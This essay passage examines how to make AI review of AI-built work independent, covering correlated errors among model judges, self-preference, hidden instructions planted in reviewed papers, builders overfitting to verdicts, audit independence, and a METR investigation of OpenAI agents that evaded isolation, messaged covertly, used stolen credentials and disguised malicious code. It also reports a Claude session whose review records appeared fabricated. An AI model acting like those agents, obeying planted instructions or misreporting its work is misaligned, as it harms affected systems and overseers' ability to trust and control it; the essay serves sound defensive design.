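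Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). The study also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

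More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

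The last three come from different developers, yet their errors were the most correlated. Each was wrong on about 8% of pairs. If two such judges made errors independently, both would be wrong on 0.6% of pairs, but at a correlation of 0.56 the formula gives 4.8%. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open models' errors, barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of the correlation, because accurate judges would all seem to err on the same mislabelled pairs. If judges made independent errors on 6% of pairs and 2% of the reference answers were wrong, the judges' errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.2. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect, but they tested this on open models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

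The correlation also determines how much a panel of judges is worth. For n judges, Hossain and colleagues use

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which describes how precisely the panel estimates an average. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models are worth only 1.4.

Other recent studies found similar or stronger effects. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

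*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a setup closer to review behind a barrier. Two roles quoted evidence from a fixed packet for and against a claim. An auditor then judged each quotation without seeing which role had proposed it or what it was supposed to show. Replacing the auditor with a larger model, or with one from another family, did not make the resulting verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

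### A weak but independent partner

Models of very different ability do make different mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. When two judges have different error rates p and q, the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Based on the averages above, a leading model and a small open model would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. A leading model can therefore share fewer errors with a weaker model than with another leading one.

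However, the small model is wrong on a third of all pairs, and in a review many of those errors would be false alarms. Adding independence didn't improve accuracy by majority vote either. The three leading models reached 93.3%, while a mixed panel of eleven, with more than twice the effective number of judges, reached 91.5%.

### Song's test of a second model

Song measured how much a second model adds to a review of finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the logs, it also planted five errors in each, or 150 in total. The same model and three others then reviewed them in 900 sessions, under ten sets of conditions. The main results for single reviews were:

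| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Builder's model, fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Builder's model, original session | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Builder's model, second review in original session | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh session was not significantly better than the original one, and GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh session of the builder's model. Only the second review in the original session differed significantly from a fresh review, and it was worse.

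Pairs of reviews differed more:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Builder's model twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Builder's model once, GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by the builder's model. The last row leaves out one piece of work because a session failed. Of the same 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82, which was not significantly more than the 76 found by GPT-5.4 alone.

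GPT-5.4's ability could explain much of the gain, since one of its reviews found 64 errors, as many as the two reviews by the builder's model combined. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the mixed pair's total only from 56.7% to 58%.

The mixed pair's errors were not independent. The builder's model missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed about 94 × 86/150 ≈ 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31. The overlap was far from complete, so the second model was still useful.

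The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. On code, a fresh session of the builder's model had a higher F1 score than any other model, but on tutorials all the other models did better than it did. Reviewers from other developers sometimes raised a new kind of false alarm by objecting to tools or features they didn't know about. Based on a rough keyword search, about 9% of their false alarms appeared to come from gaps or biases in what the reviewer had learned.

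### Problems with Song's records

The comparison between fresh and original sessions relies on weak records. A Claude session ran the 360 reviews that used the builder's model and copied the results into files without keeping the raw output. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. For one run in the original session, 92% of the error descriptions appear word for word in the script that created the files. Song could not confirm that these were real reviews, so he excluded the run. He describes the remaining records as unverified.

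Excluding the suspect run weakens his earlier finding. He had first reported that fresh-session review had a significant advantage over review in the original session, but he had tested only the first of three runs. The fresh sessions' F1 scores in the three runs were 37%, 25% and 24%, so the first was unusually good. Across all usable runs, the advantage is 1.5 points, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.26. Including the suspect run would have lowered the p-value to 0.021.

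The fresh sessions saw only the finished work, while the original session had also seen the request. A fresh session that also received the request scored 23.8%, below the original session's 27.1%. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the conversation.

The result for pairs uses each reviewer's first run, which was the best run for the builder's model. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of the builder's model 30% to 43%. The software that matched findings to planted errors compared Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 first-run reviews by the builder's model were in English, so it may have undercounted that model's findings. GPT-5.4 could also read files in its working directory, and Song doesn't know which directory that was, though nothing in its reviews suggests that it saw the answers.

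Song also ran the comparison on another group's published data, where the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model. Chance could easily explain that difference.

### Capability or independence?

Song's result seems to conflict with Sion and April's, where a reviewer from another developer found fewer faults than a reviewer that used the builder's own model. Both results could come from the same mixture of capability and independence, as these invented detection rates show:

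| | Faults in model A's work | Faults in model B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A finds | 50% | 65% |
| Reviewer B finds | 45% | 40% |

Model A is the better reviewer, finding 57.5% of the faults on average, compared with 42.5% for Model B. Independence also helps, since the models find on average 55% of the faults in each other's work and 45% in their own.

If a study used only A as the builder, the other model would do worse, as Sion and April found, and researchers could wrongly conclude that independence has no benefit. If only B were the builder, A would find 25 points more than B. Researchers might attribute the whole gain to independence, although 15 of those points come from A being the better reviewer. Song's study also had only one builder, and GPT-5.4 was the strongest outside reviewer.

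Separating the two effects requires every model to review every model's work, including its own. Jin and colleagues did this with their six models, so their evidence of shared errors is more convincing than the evidence from either single-builder study. Nobody has yet done this for sealed reviews of software with current models.

Until someone does, a team that can run only one review should choose the reviewer that performs best on the team's own planted faults and past mistakes, regardless of who developed it. If the team can run two, it should also test reviewers in pairs, because the two best individual reviewers may not make the best pair.

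### When two reviewers read the same assessment

A common source of information can make two reviewers' errors more alike even if they never communicate. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) models a journal editor who can give an AI assessment of a manuscript to both human reviewers, to one or to neither. If both receive it, each review may improve, but the reviewers may also investigate the same issues and repeat the same mistakes, so the editor may learn less from the two reviews together. If only one receives it, the editor can benefit from the assessment and still get an independent investigation from the other reviewer.

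The joint miss formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of faults without the assessment and 20% with it, and two reviewers who both read it have a correlation of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

| Who reads the assessment | Calculation | Faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Both | 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 12% |
| One | 0.2 × 0.3 | 6% |

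When both reviewers read the assessment, each improves but the pair gets worse. This ranking depends on the correlation between their misses. If the correlation were 0.1 when both read the assessment, the chance that both miss would be only 5.6%, and sharing the assessment with both would be slightly better than giving it to one.

The shop faces the same choice with the output of a bug scanner or an earlier AI review. Delaying such a report until the reviewers have finished may not be enough. Gans notes that reviewers who know which issues a later report will cover may change what they investigate. For example, a reviewer that expects a security scan might skip security.

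Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the assessment and compare how much the reviewers disagree. This comparison doesn't require knowing how good each manuscript is. The shop can go further by planting faults and counting the ones that both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 40 of 200 planted faults and their errors are independent, they should have about 8 misses in common. If they have 24 in common, the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

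## How does information cross the barrier?

A builder and a reviewer can make the same mistakes even if no information passes between them, but in practice some usually does. Even if the builder's account of its work is deleted from the review packet, the reviewer may recognise the builder's style, read a comment written to influence it, or find the builder's notes in a shared folder. The builder also learns about the reviewer's tests from each verdict.

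### The work can reveal its author

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to favour them over others. If this were true of reviewers generally, deleting the builder's name would not hide the builder's identity from a reviewer that runs on the same model.

Later studies questioned how much of this "self-preference" was bias. A model that wrote the better answer is right to prefer it, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgement of the answer's quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another problem. A model that gets a maths question wrong often can't see that its answer is wrong, but it may have just as much trouble with another model's wrong answer. They therefore measured

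excess self-preference = P(judge prefers its own worse answer) − P(judge prefers another model's worse answer)

where both worse answers compete against the same better one. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, these probabilities were 54% and 34%, so the excess was 20 percentage points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference remained after this correction. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no excess at all.

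Models are also poor at identifying which model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 2,000 texts. The models were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

But a reviewer can favour familiar work without recognising it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did. The average difference was 1.22 places, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 2.94. On 200 of the questions, showing the names reduced the average difference slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so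 hiding names gave no protection. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so it is unclear whether the models overrated their own answers or the others underrated them.

Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older families of open models. A response got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family as its writer than from judges in other families, even though no model judged its own text. The same-family judges could also predict the text more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

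Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded two models that barely distinguished between selections. After accounting for selection quality and each judge's strictness, they found that the other eight showed no overall preference for their own selections. With all ten included, the models favored their own by 0.18 points overall.

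Labels had a larger effect. Models scored selections labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

Disguising who wrote an answer helps only to a point. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then preferred their own wrong answers less often, and restyling code had a similar effect. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, so that both answers had the same style, it preferred its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with. Disguise can't remove that agreement, because it comes from errors that the builder and reviewer share.

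The shop should still remove names and labels such as "your earlier work", and an automatic code formatter may help hide differences in style.

Making the verdict depend less on the reviewer's taste is more useful. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on criteria that were easier to verify. A script that produces two transactions refutes the payment claim no matter who wrote the code, although a reviewer that likes the code may not look as hard for such a script.

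### Text addressed to the reviewer

A packet can contain text meant to influence the verdict, for example in a code comment, a log entry or a document the builder copied from elsewhere. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden instructions in scientific papers raised the average rating from each of the five AI reviewers tested.

Existing defences include filters for suspicious text, detectors for unusual wording, and training that gives the developer's instructions priority over anything in a document. Xin and colleagues object that these defences either stay fixed while attacks change or were designed for short texts. Their method alternates between training two models. One learns to write instructions hidden in a paper, and the other, the reviewer, learns to give the altered paper the same review as the clean one. Under attack, the trained reviewer ranked papers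 more accurately than the other defences they tested.

This method also has limits. The trained reviewer resisted most but not all of the manipulation. The researchers trained only one reviewer model, and training it to ignore hidden text doesn't make its reviews any better. They also cite work by Baumann and colleagues in which stylistic changes alone raised AI reviewers' scores, so a filter that looks for instructions would not be enough.

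Filtering is harder for software because some of the text is evidence. The shop can delete comments without changing what the code does, but a reviewer may need the error messages and logs. The shop should therefore also limit what a persuasive sentence could achieve:

- The reviewer writes and freezes its first tests before it sees anything the builder wrote, so text in the code cannot weaken those tests.
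- A separate program runs the tests and applies the verdict rules. The reviewer cannot turn a failed test into a pass or approve a release.
- A second reviewer gets a copy of the code without comments, and a person looks at any disagreement.

None of this helps if the hidden text is in the specification, which the reviewer has to follow. A person should therefore approve the specification before the builder starts. Hidden text could still lead a reviewer that has read the code to write fewer tests.

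### Shared files, tools and memory

Leaving the builder's account out of the prompt doesn't help if the reviewer can open it as a file. GPT-5.4 may have had this kind of access in Song's cross-model study, where it could read files in an unrecorded directory. The study's answer key listed the location, description and correction of every planted error, though nothing in GPT-5.4's reviews suggests that it found the key.

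The prompts in that study are also uncertain. The builder's model did its reviews through a different coding agent, and nobody recorded the prompts those sessions received. Both agents also added their own instructions, so a developer who saves only the text they typed may not know everything the reviewer was told.

Information can also cross the barrier when conclusions are passed along a chain of reviewers. Song describes a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled the same task in turn. The later stages could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This was only a pilot, but the result fits Brown and colleagues' finding that a confident verdict can override a reviewer's own checks.

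The remedy is to control the whole environment as well as the prompt. For the shop, this means:

- starting each review on a clean machine that holds only the sealed packet, without the builder's folders, saved memory or version history (where the messages attached to changes often repeat the builder's reasoning);
- giving the reviewer its own test database, since the builder's may contain notes or leftover records;
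- saving the complete prompt and a list of the files available, and logging every file the reviewer opens and every network request it makes;
- storing hidden tests where the builder's account has no access.

Bernstein's review gate automatically searches the prompt for the builder's exact words. A search like this would miss a paraphrase of those words in the prompt, or the words themselves in a file.

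### Verdicts teach the builder

Suppose a faulty version of the payment code has a 10% chance of passing any one review. If the builder can keep submitting faulty versions and the rounds are independent, the chance that at least one passes within ten rounds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. The builder doesn't have to learn anything for this to happen. If it does learn, and its chance of passing rises by 5 percentage points each round, from 10% to 55%, the total is 98%.

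Learning to pass a particular test without getting better at the task is called overfitting, and even a single number per round can be enough to cause it. Suppose the reviewer tests the shop's fraud filter on 100 secret payments and reports only how many the filter classified correctly. The builder submits 25 filters that classify payments at random, and reverses any filter that scores below 50. By luck, each filter now gets about 54 right. A final filter that takes a majority vote of the 25 gets about 66 right, although it would still get only half of new payments right. For k random filters and n secret payments, the score is too high by roughly

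√(k/n) / π

which is 0.16 here. With 10,000 secret payments, it would be only 0.016. A builder can cause the same problem without intending to, just by keeping each change that raises the score.

The usual statistical guarantees for a test set assume that the analyst chose what to test before seeing any results. Here the final filter depends on earlier scores from the same payments, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues showed that a test set can remain valid for many such rounds if each answer reveals little about it. Their "reusable holdout" compares a filter's score on data the builder already has with its score on the secret data. It returns only the score on the builder's own data if the two are close, and the secret score with random noise added if they differ too much. The noise limits how much the builder can learn about individual payments,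 but the test set still stops being reliable once the method has revealed enough differences.

Noisy scores are less useful for the payment claim, because the builder needs an exact counterexample to repair the code. Suppose the shop withheld counterexamples and reported only "fail". The builder could then decide in advance what to submit after one failure, after two, and so on. Its ten versions would not depend on the details of the tests, so the chance that at least one passes would be at most the sum of their separate chances. If each had a 1% chance, that chance could not exceed 10%. Counterexamples remove this limit, because the builder can design its next version around them.

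### Does another review help?

Repeated rounds also affect the reviewer. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 30 pieces of work from the cross-model study either once or twice. Each piece contained five planted errors.

| Reviews | Planted errors found per piece | False alarms per piece | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two, the second with questions from the first | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
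| Two, the second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two, the second starting fresh | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

(Song counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, so some may have been real faults.)

A second review found a few more errors but added many more false alarms. Song attributes this to reviewers inventing findings when they are asked for new ones after running out of obvious errors. Giving reviewers answers to their questions, written by a new session that saw only the work and the questions, made no significant difference. In a pilot, some reviewers began criticising the answers instead of the work.

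The fresh second review scored low partly because Song combined the findings from both reviews and penalized repeated reports of the same error. A majority vote avoids this problem. Three separate reviews combined by majority vote scored 0.393, the best result in the study but only slightly better than one review.

The builder never revised its work in this experiment, so the results don't show what a builder learns from verdicts or whether a second review helps after a repair. They suggest that the shop shouldn't keep asking for reviews of an unchanged version. If it counts every finding, false alarms will accumulate, and if it accepts the first pass, each extra review gives a faulty version another chance to pass.

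The shop needs another review after a repair, and it can combine several safeguards. A fresh reviewer won't be influenced by the previous verdict. A limit on rounds gives the builder fewer chances to pass by luck. Held-back tests, which the shop runs only at the end, check the code on cases the builder has had no feedback about. The table assumes that a faulty version has a 10% chance of passing each round and, independently, a 10% chance of passing the held-back tests.

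| Procedure | Chance that a faulty version gets through | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten rounds, each with a fresh reviewer | 65% | Each reviewer is another chance to pass by luck. |
| Up to three rounds | 27% | A person has to deal with any faults that remain. |
| Up to ten rounds, then held-back tests | 6.5% | The shop needs new held-back tests after a failure. |
| Up to three rounds, then held-back tests | 2.7% | Both of the drawbacks above apply. |

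The figures for held-back tests are optimistic if the same reviewer wrote both sets of tests, because one misreading of the specification could weaken both. The shop should count rounds per claim rather than per session, so that the builder can't reset the limit by starting a new session. Rerunning every earlier counterexample would catch a repair that brings back an old fault.

### Have barriers inside securities firms held?

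Criminal cases such as the one at Kidder Peabody show that barriers inside securities firms sometimes fail, but they don't show how often. Researchers have instead searched trading records for leaks.

*Know Your Customer*, a 2022 working paper by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, combined records of German banks' own share trading with a register of their loans. A bank that lends to a company may learn confidential information that its traders shouldn't use. In the two weeks before good news about a borrower, the banks that lent to it tended to build positions that would profit if its shares rose. Before bad news they did the opposite, even when the news was unscheduled, and they closed the positions soon afterwards. The researchers found that expertise in particular industries or companies could not explain the pattern.

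An earlier study, *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012), found little evidence that investment banks' clients traded on confidential information from the banks' other business. The two results could both be right, because the later study concerns banks' own trading and this one concerns their clients' trading.

These researchers couldn't observe who told whom, so they had to infer leaks from trades. A developer can test an AI review by experiment, keeping the sealed packet the same but changing the builder's private notes so that retries are described as safe in half of the reviews and unsafe in the other half. If the barrier holds, the verdicts in the two groups should differ only by chance. With 100 reviews in each group and about half of them rejecting the claim, a difference in rejection rates of more than about 14 percentage points would be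 strong evidence of a leak, but a small leak could easily go unnoticed.

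## Who must control the reviewer?

The builder's side (the builder, the software that runs it and the team that wants its work released) can control the reviewer even if no information crosses the barrier. They can choose a lenient reviewer, narrow its instructions, rerun it until it approves the code, ignore a refutation, or switch to another reviewer.

### Five ways to get a pass

Suppose the shop's payment code charges a customer twice after a new login. The team has tested five review models on old code, and they missed such faults in 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of reviews (invented numbers). A team with a deadline may prefer the most lenient model because it causes the fewest delays. The fault would get through 60% of the time, compared with 40% if the software drew one of the five at random. Someone who isn't responsible for the release date should approve a list of reviewers based on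 how well they catch planted faults, and the software should draw from that list.

The team could also tell the reviewer to test retries "within a customer's session", or to report only problems that "clearly block the release". Neither instruction repeats the builder's reasoning, so searching the prompt for the builder's words would find nothing. The person who approved the claim should write the reviewer's instructions, choose its tools and budget, and seal all of this with the packet.

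If the code fails review, the team can delete the result and run the review again on the same code. Each new run gives faulty code another chance to pass by luck. To prevent this, a log outside the team's control should record every run, and only the first completed run should count. A run that crashes can be replaced, but its record stays in the log.

The team can also overrule the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer supplies a script that produces two transactions, and the release manager closes the report as "unrealistic". The manager may have a good reason to accept the risk and release the code, such as a worse fault in the version customers use now, but the claim is still false. The verdict should remain "refuted" unless someone outside the team finds that the script is broken or contradicts the specification.

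Finally, after three blocked releases, the team may replace the reviewer because it "raises too many false alarms". That may be true, but someone outside the team should decide, after running the old and new reviewers on the same set of sound programs and programs with planted faults.

When the reviewer is a subagent of the builder's session, the builder can do most of this itself.

### What IEEE 1012 requires

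The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe independence in software verification as freedom from interference or restraint. They warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut verification when large changes call for more. The three kinds of independence in IEEE standard 1012 protect against different forms of this pressure.

| Kind | What the standard requires of people | Equivalent for an AI reviewer |
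|---|---|---|
| Technical | Verifiers who did not develop the system form their own understanding of it and use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developers. | A fresh context, possibly a different model, and test software that the builder did not write |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when. It reports to the developers and to the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. | A service that the builder cannot start, configure or stop, and that sends its verdict directly to whoever decides on the release |
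| Financial | An organisation independent of the developers controls the verification budget, so nobody can divert the money. | A fixed allowance of computing time, and a reviewer whose rewards do not depend on a pass |

The requirement to test shared tools is easy to overlook. Running sound tests of each type on a correct program would have exposed the defect in the test software that Sion and April used. They conclude that such software should reject a test it can't run instead of reporting a failure.

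An AI reviewer's managerial independence needs stronger technical protection than a human reviewer's. A human reviewer can complain, resign or call a regulator if a manager suppresses a report, but a model session ends when someone stops it, and the next session has no record of it. The organization therefore has to set access permissions that let the builder's account submit an evidence packet but not edit the reviewer's prompt, cancel its run or delete its verdict.

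Sion and April replace financial independence with "incentive independence", because a model has no salary. But the reviewer still needs a token budget. If the team can limit a review to a few thousand tokens, the reviewer may only be able to read the code and give an opinion. Sion and April also forbid the reviewer from repairing faults, because that would make it a second builder with a builder's incentives.

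Few organisations would have the resources to do all of this for every change. The current edition of the IEEE standard sets different requirements for different "integrity levels". The shop could likewise require full independence for code that charges cards and accept a subagent's review for a new button colour.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

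Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample had 473 plants. By lottery, 240 continued to hire their own auditors, and the other 233 entered a new system for two years:

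- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, which the researchers call "backchecks".
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

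Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that had hired their own auditors. There, the auditors had reported 7% of airborne dust readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditor's report | Backcheck |
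|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the second row of the table shows.

Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

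Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends on a few extreme readings at plants in the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

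The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

Random assignment also works for AI reviewers, provided that the reviewers on the list differ. Drawing one of ten sessions of the same model with the same instructions is no different from assigning that model without a draw.

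Backchecks should work even better for software, because a second reviewer can rerun the first one's tests on the same sealed code. In Gujarat, the typical backcheck came ten days after the audit, and a plant's emissions could change in that time. If each review has a 20% chance of being backchecked, and a backcheck always reveals a skipped test, a reviewer that skips tests in ten reviews has a 0.8^10 ≈ 11% chance of escaping detection.

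For an AI reviewer, the equivalent of the fixed fee is a fixed computing budget. A fee below the cost of sampling encouraged auditors to report without sampling, and a token limit too low to run the tests could similarly lead an AI reviewer to report without running them. Sion and April's full procedure used about 126,000 extra tokens per run, so anyone who set a much lower limit would in effect be choosing a weaker review.

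A model session has no income or reputation to protect, so the rules on pay and disqualification should apply to the company that sells the reviewer. If customers leave after blocked releases, that company has a reason to make the next version more lenient, much as auditors in Gujarat could win business by being known for leniency. If the shop trains its own reviewer, the training reward takes the place of pay.

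The plants' response depended on a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. Accurate verdicts on the payment code will likewise change little if nobody can stop a release.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

AI developers face the same questions when outsiders review them. In July 2026, about 700 of the OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages.

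Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their work:

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choice of investigators | OpenAI invited them. |
| Period under investigation | OpenAI set it, from June 26 to July 13. |
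| Questions | The two sides agreed on seven. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the other. |
| Evidence | OpenAI retrieved it. The investigators could request more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. |
| Payment | METR took none, apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR could describe the scope and terms, and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement. |

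The investigators still had substantial access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and they interviewed nine researchers. They also got better evidence by pointing out gaps in the first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board.

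To test whether this set was complete, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The shop could do the same by picking charges at random from its bank's records and looking for each one in the builder's logs.

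The reviewers had to take other matters on trust or leave them out. They could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, before this attack, and assured the reviewers that they were missing no critical steps. It copied the main board only on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but couldn't rule it out. The agreement also excluded the causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack.

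The analysis was also not independent of the agents under investigation. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the analysis did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

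Refusing payment didn't free METR from every pressure either, because it still needs companies to invite it in for future investigations. Its investigators write that they were aware that harsh treatment could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR has called for broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation would trace the behaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggests that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently serious incidents.

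### Illinois SB 315

Under SB 315, which Illinois's governor signed in July 2026, large developers of the most advanced AI models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, whether or not an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A developer could pass this audit even if its model is dangerous in ways the Act doesn't cover.

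The Act addresses several of the weaknesses in METR's position. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit report must describe the method and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. But the developer publishes only a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state also receives a redacted copy.

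The developer still chooses the auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a requirement that the developer "retain" an independent third party with expertise in AI safety. Banning pay that depends on the result doesn't remove an auditor's hope of being hired again the next year, and that hope gave auditors in Gujarat a reason to be lenient.

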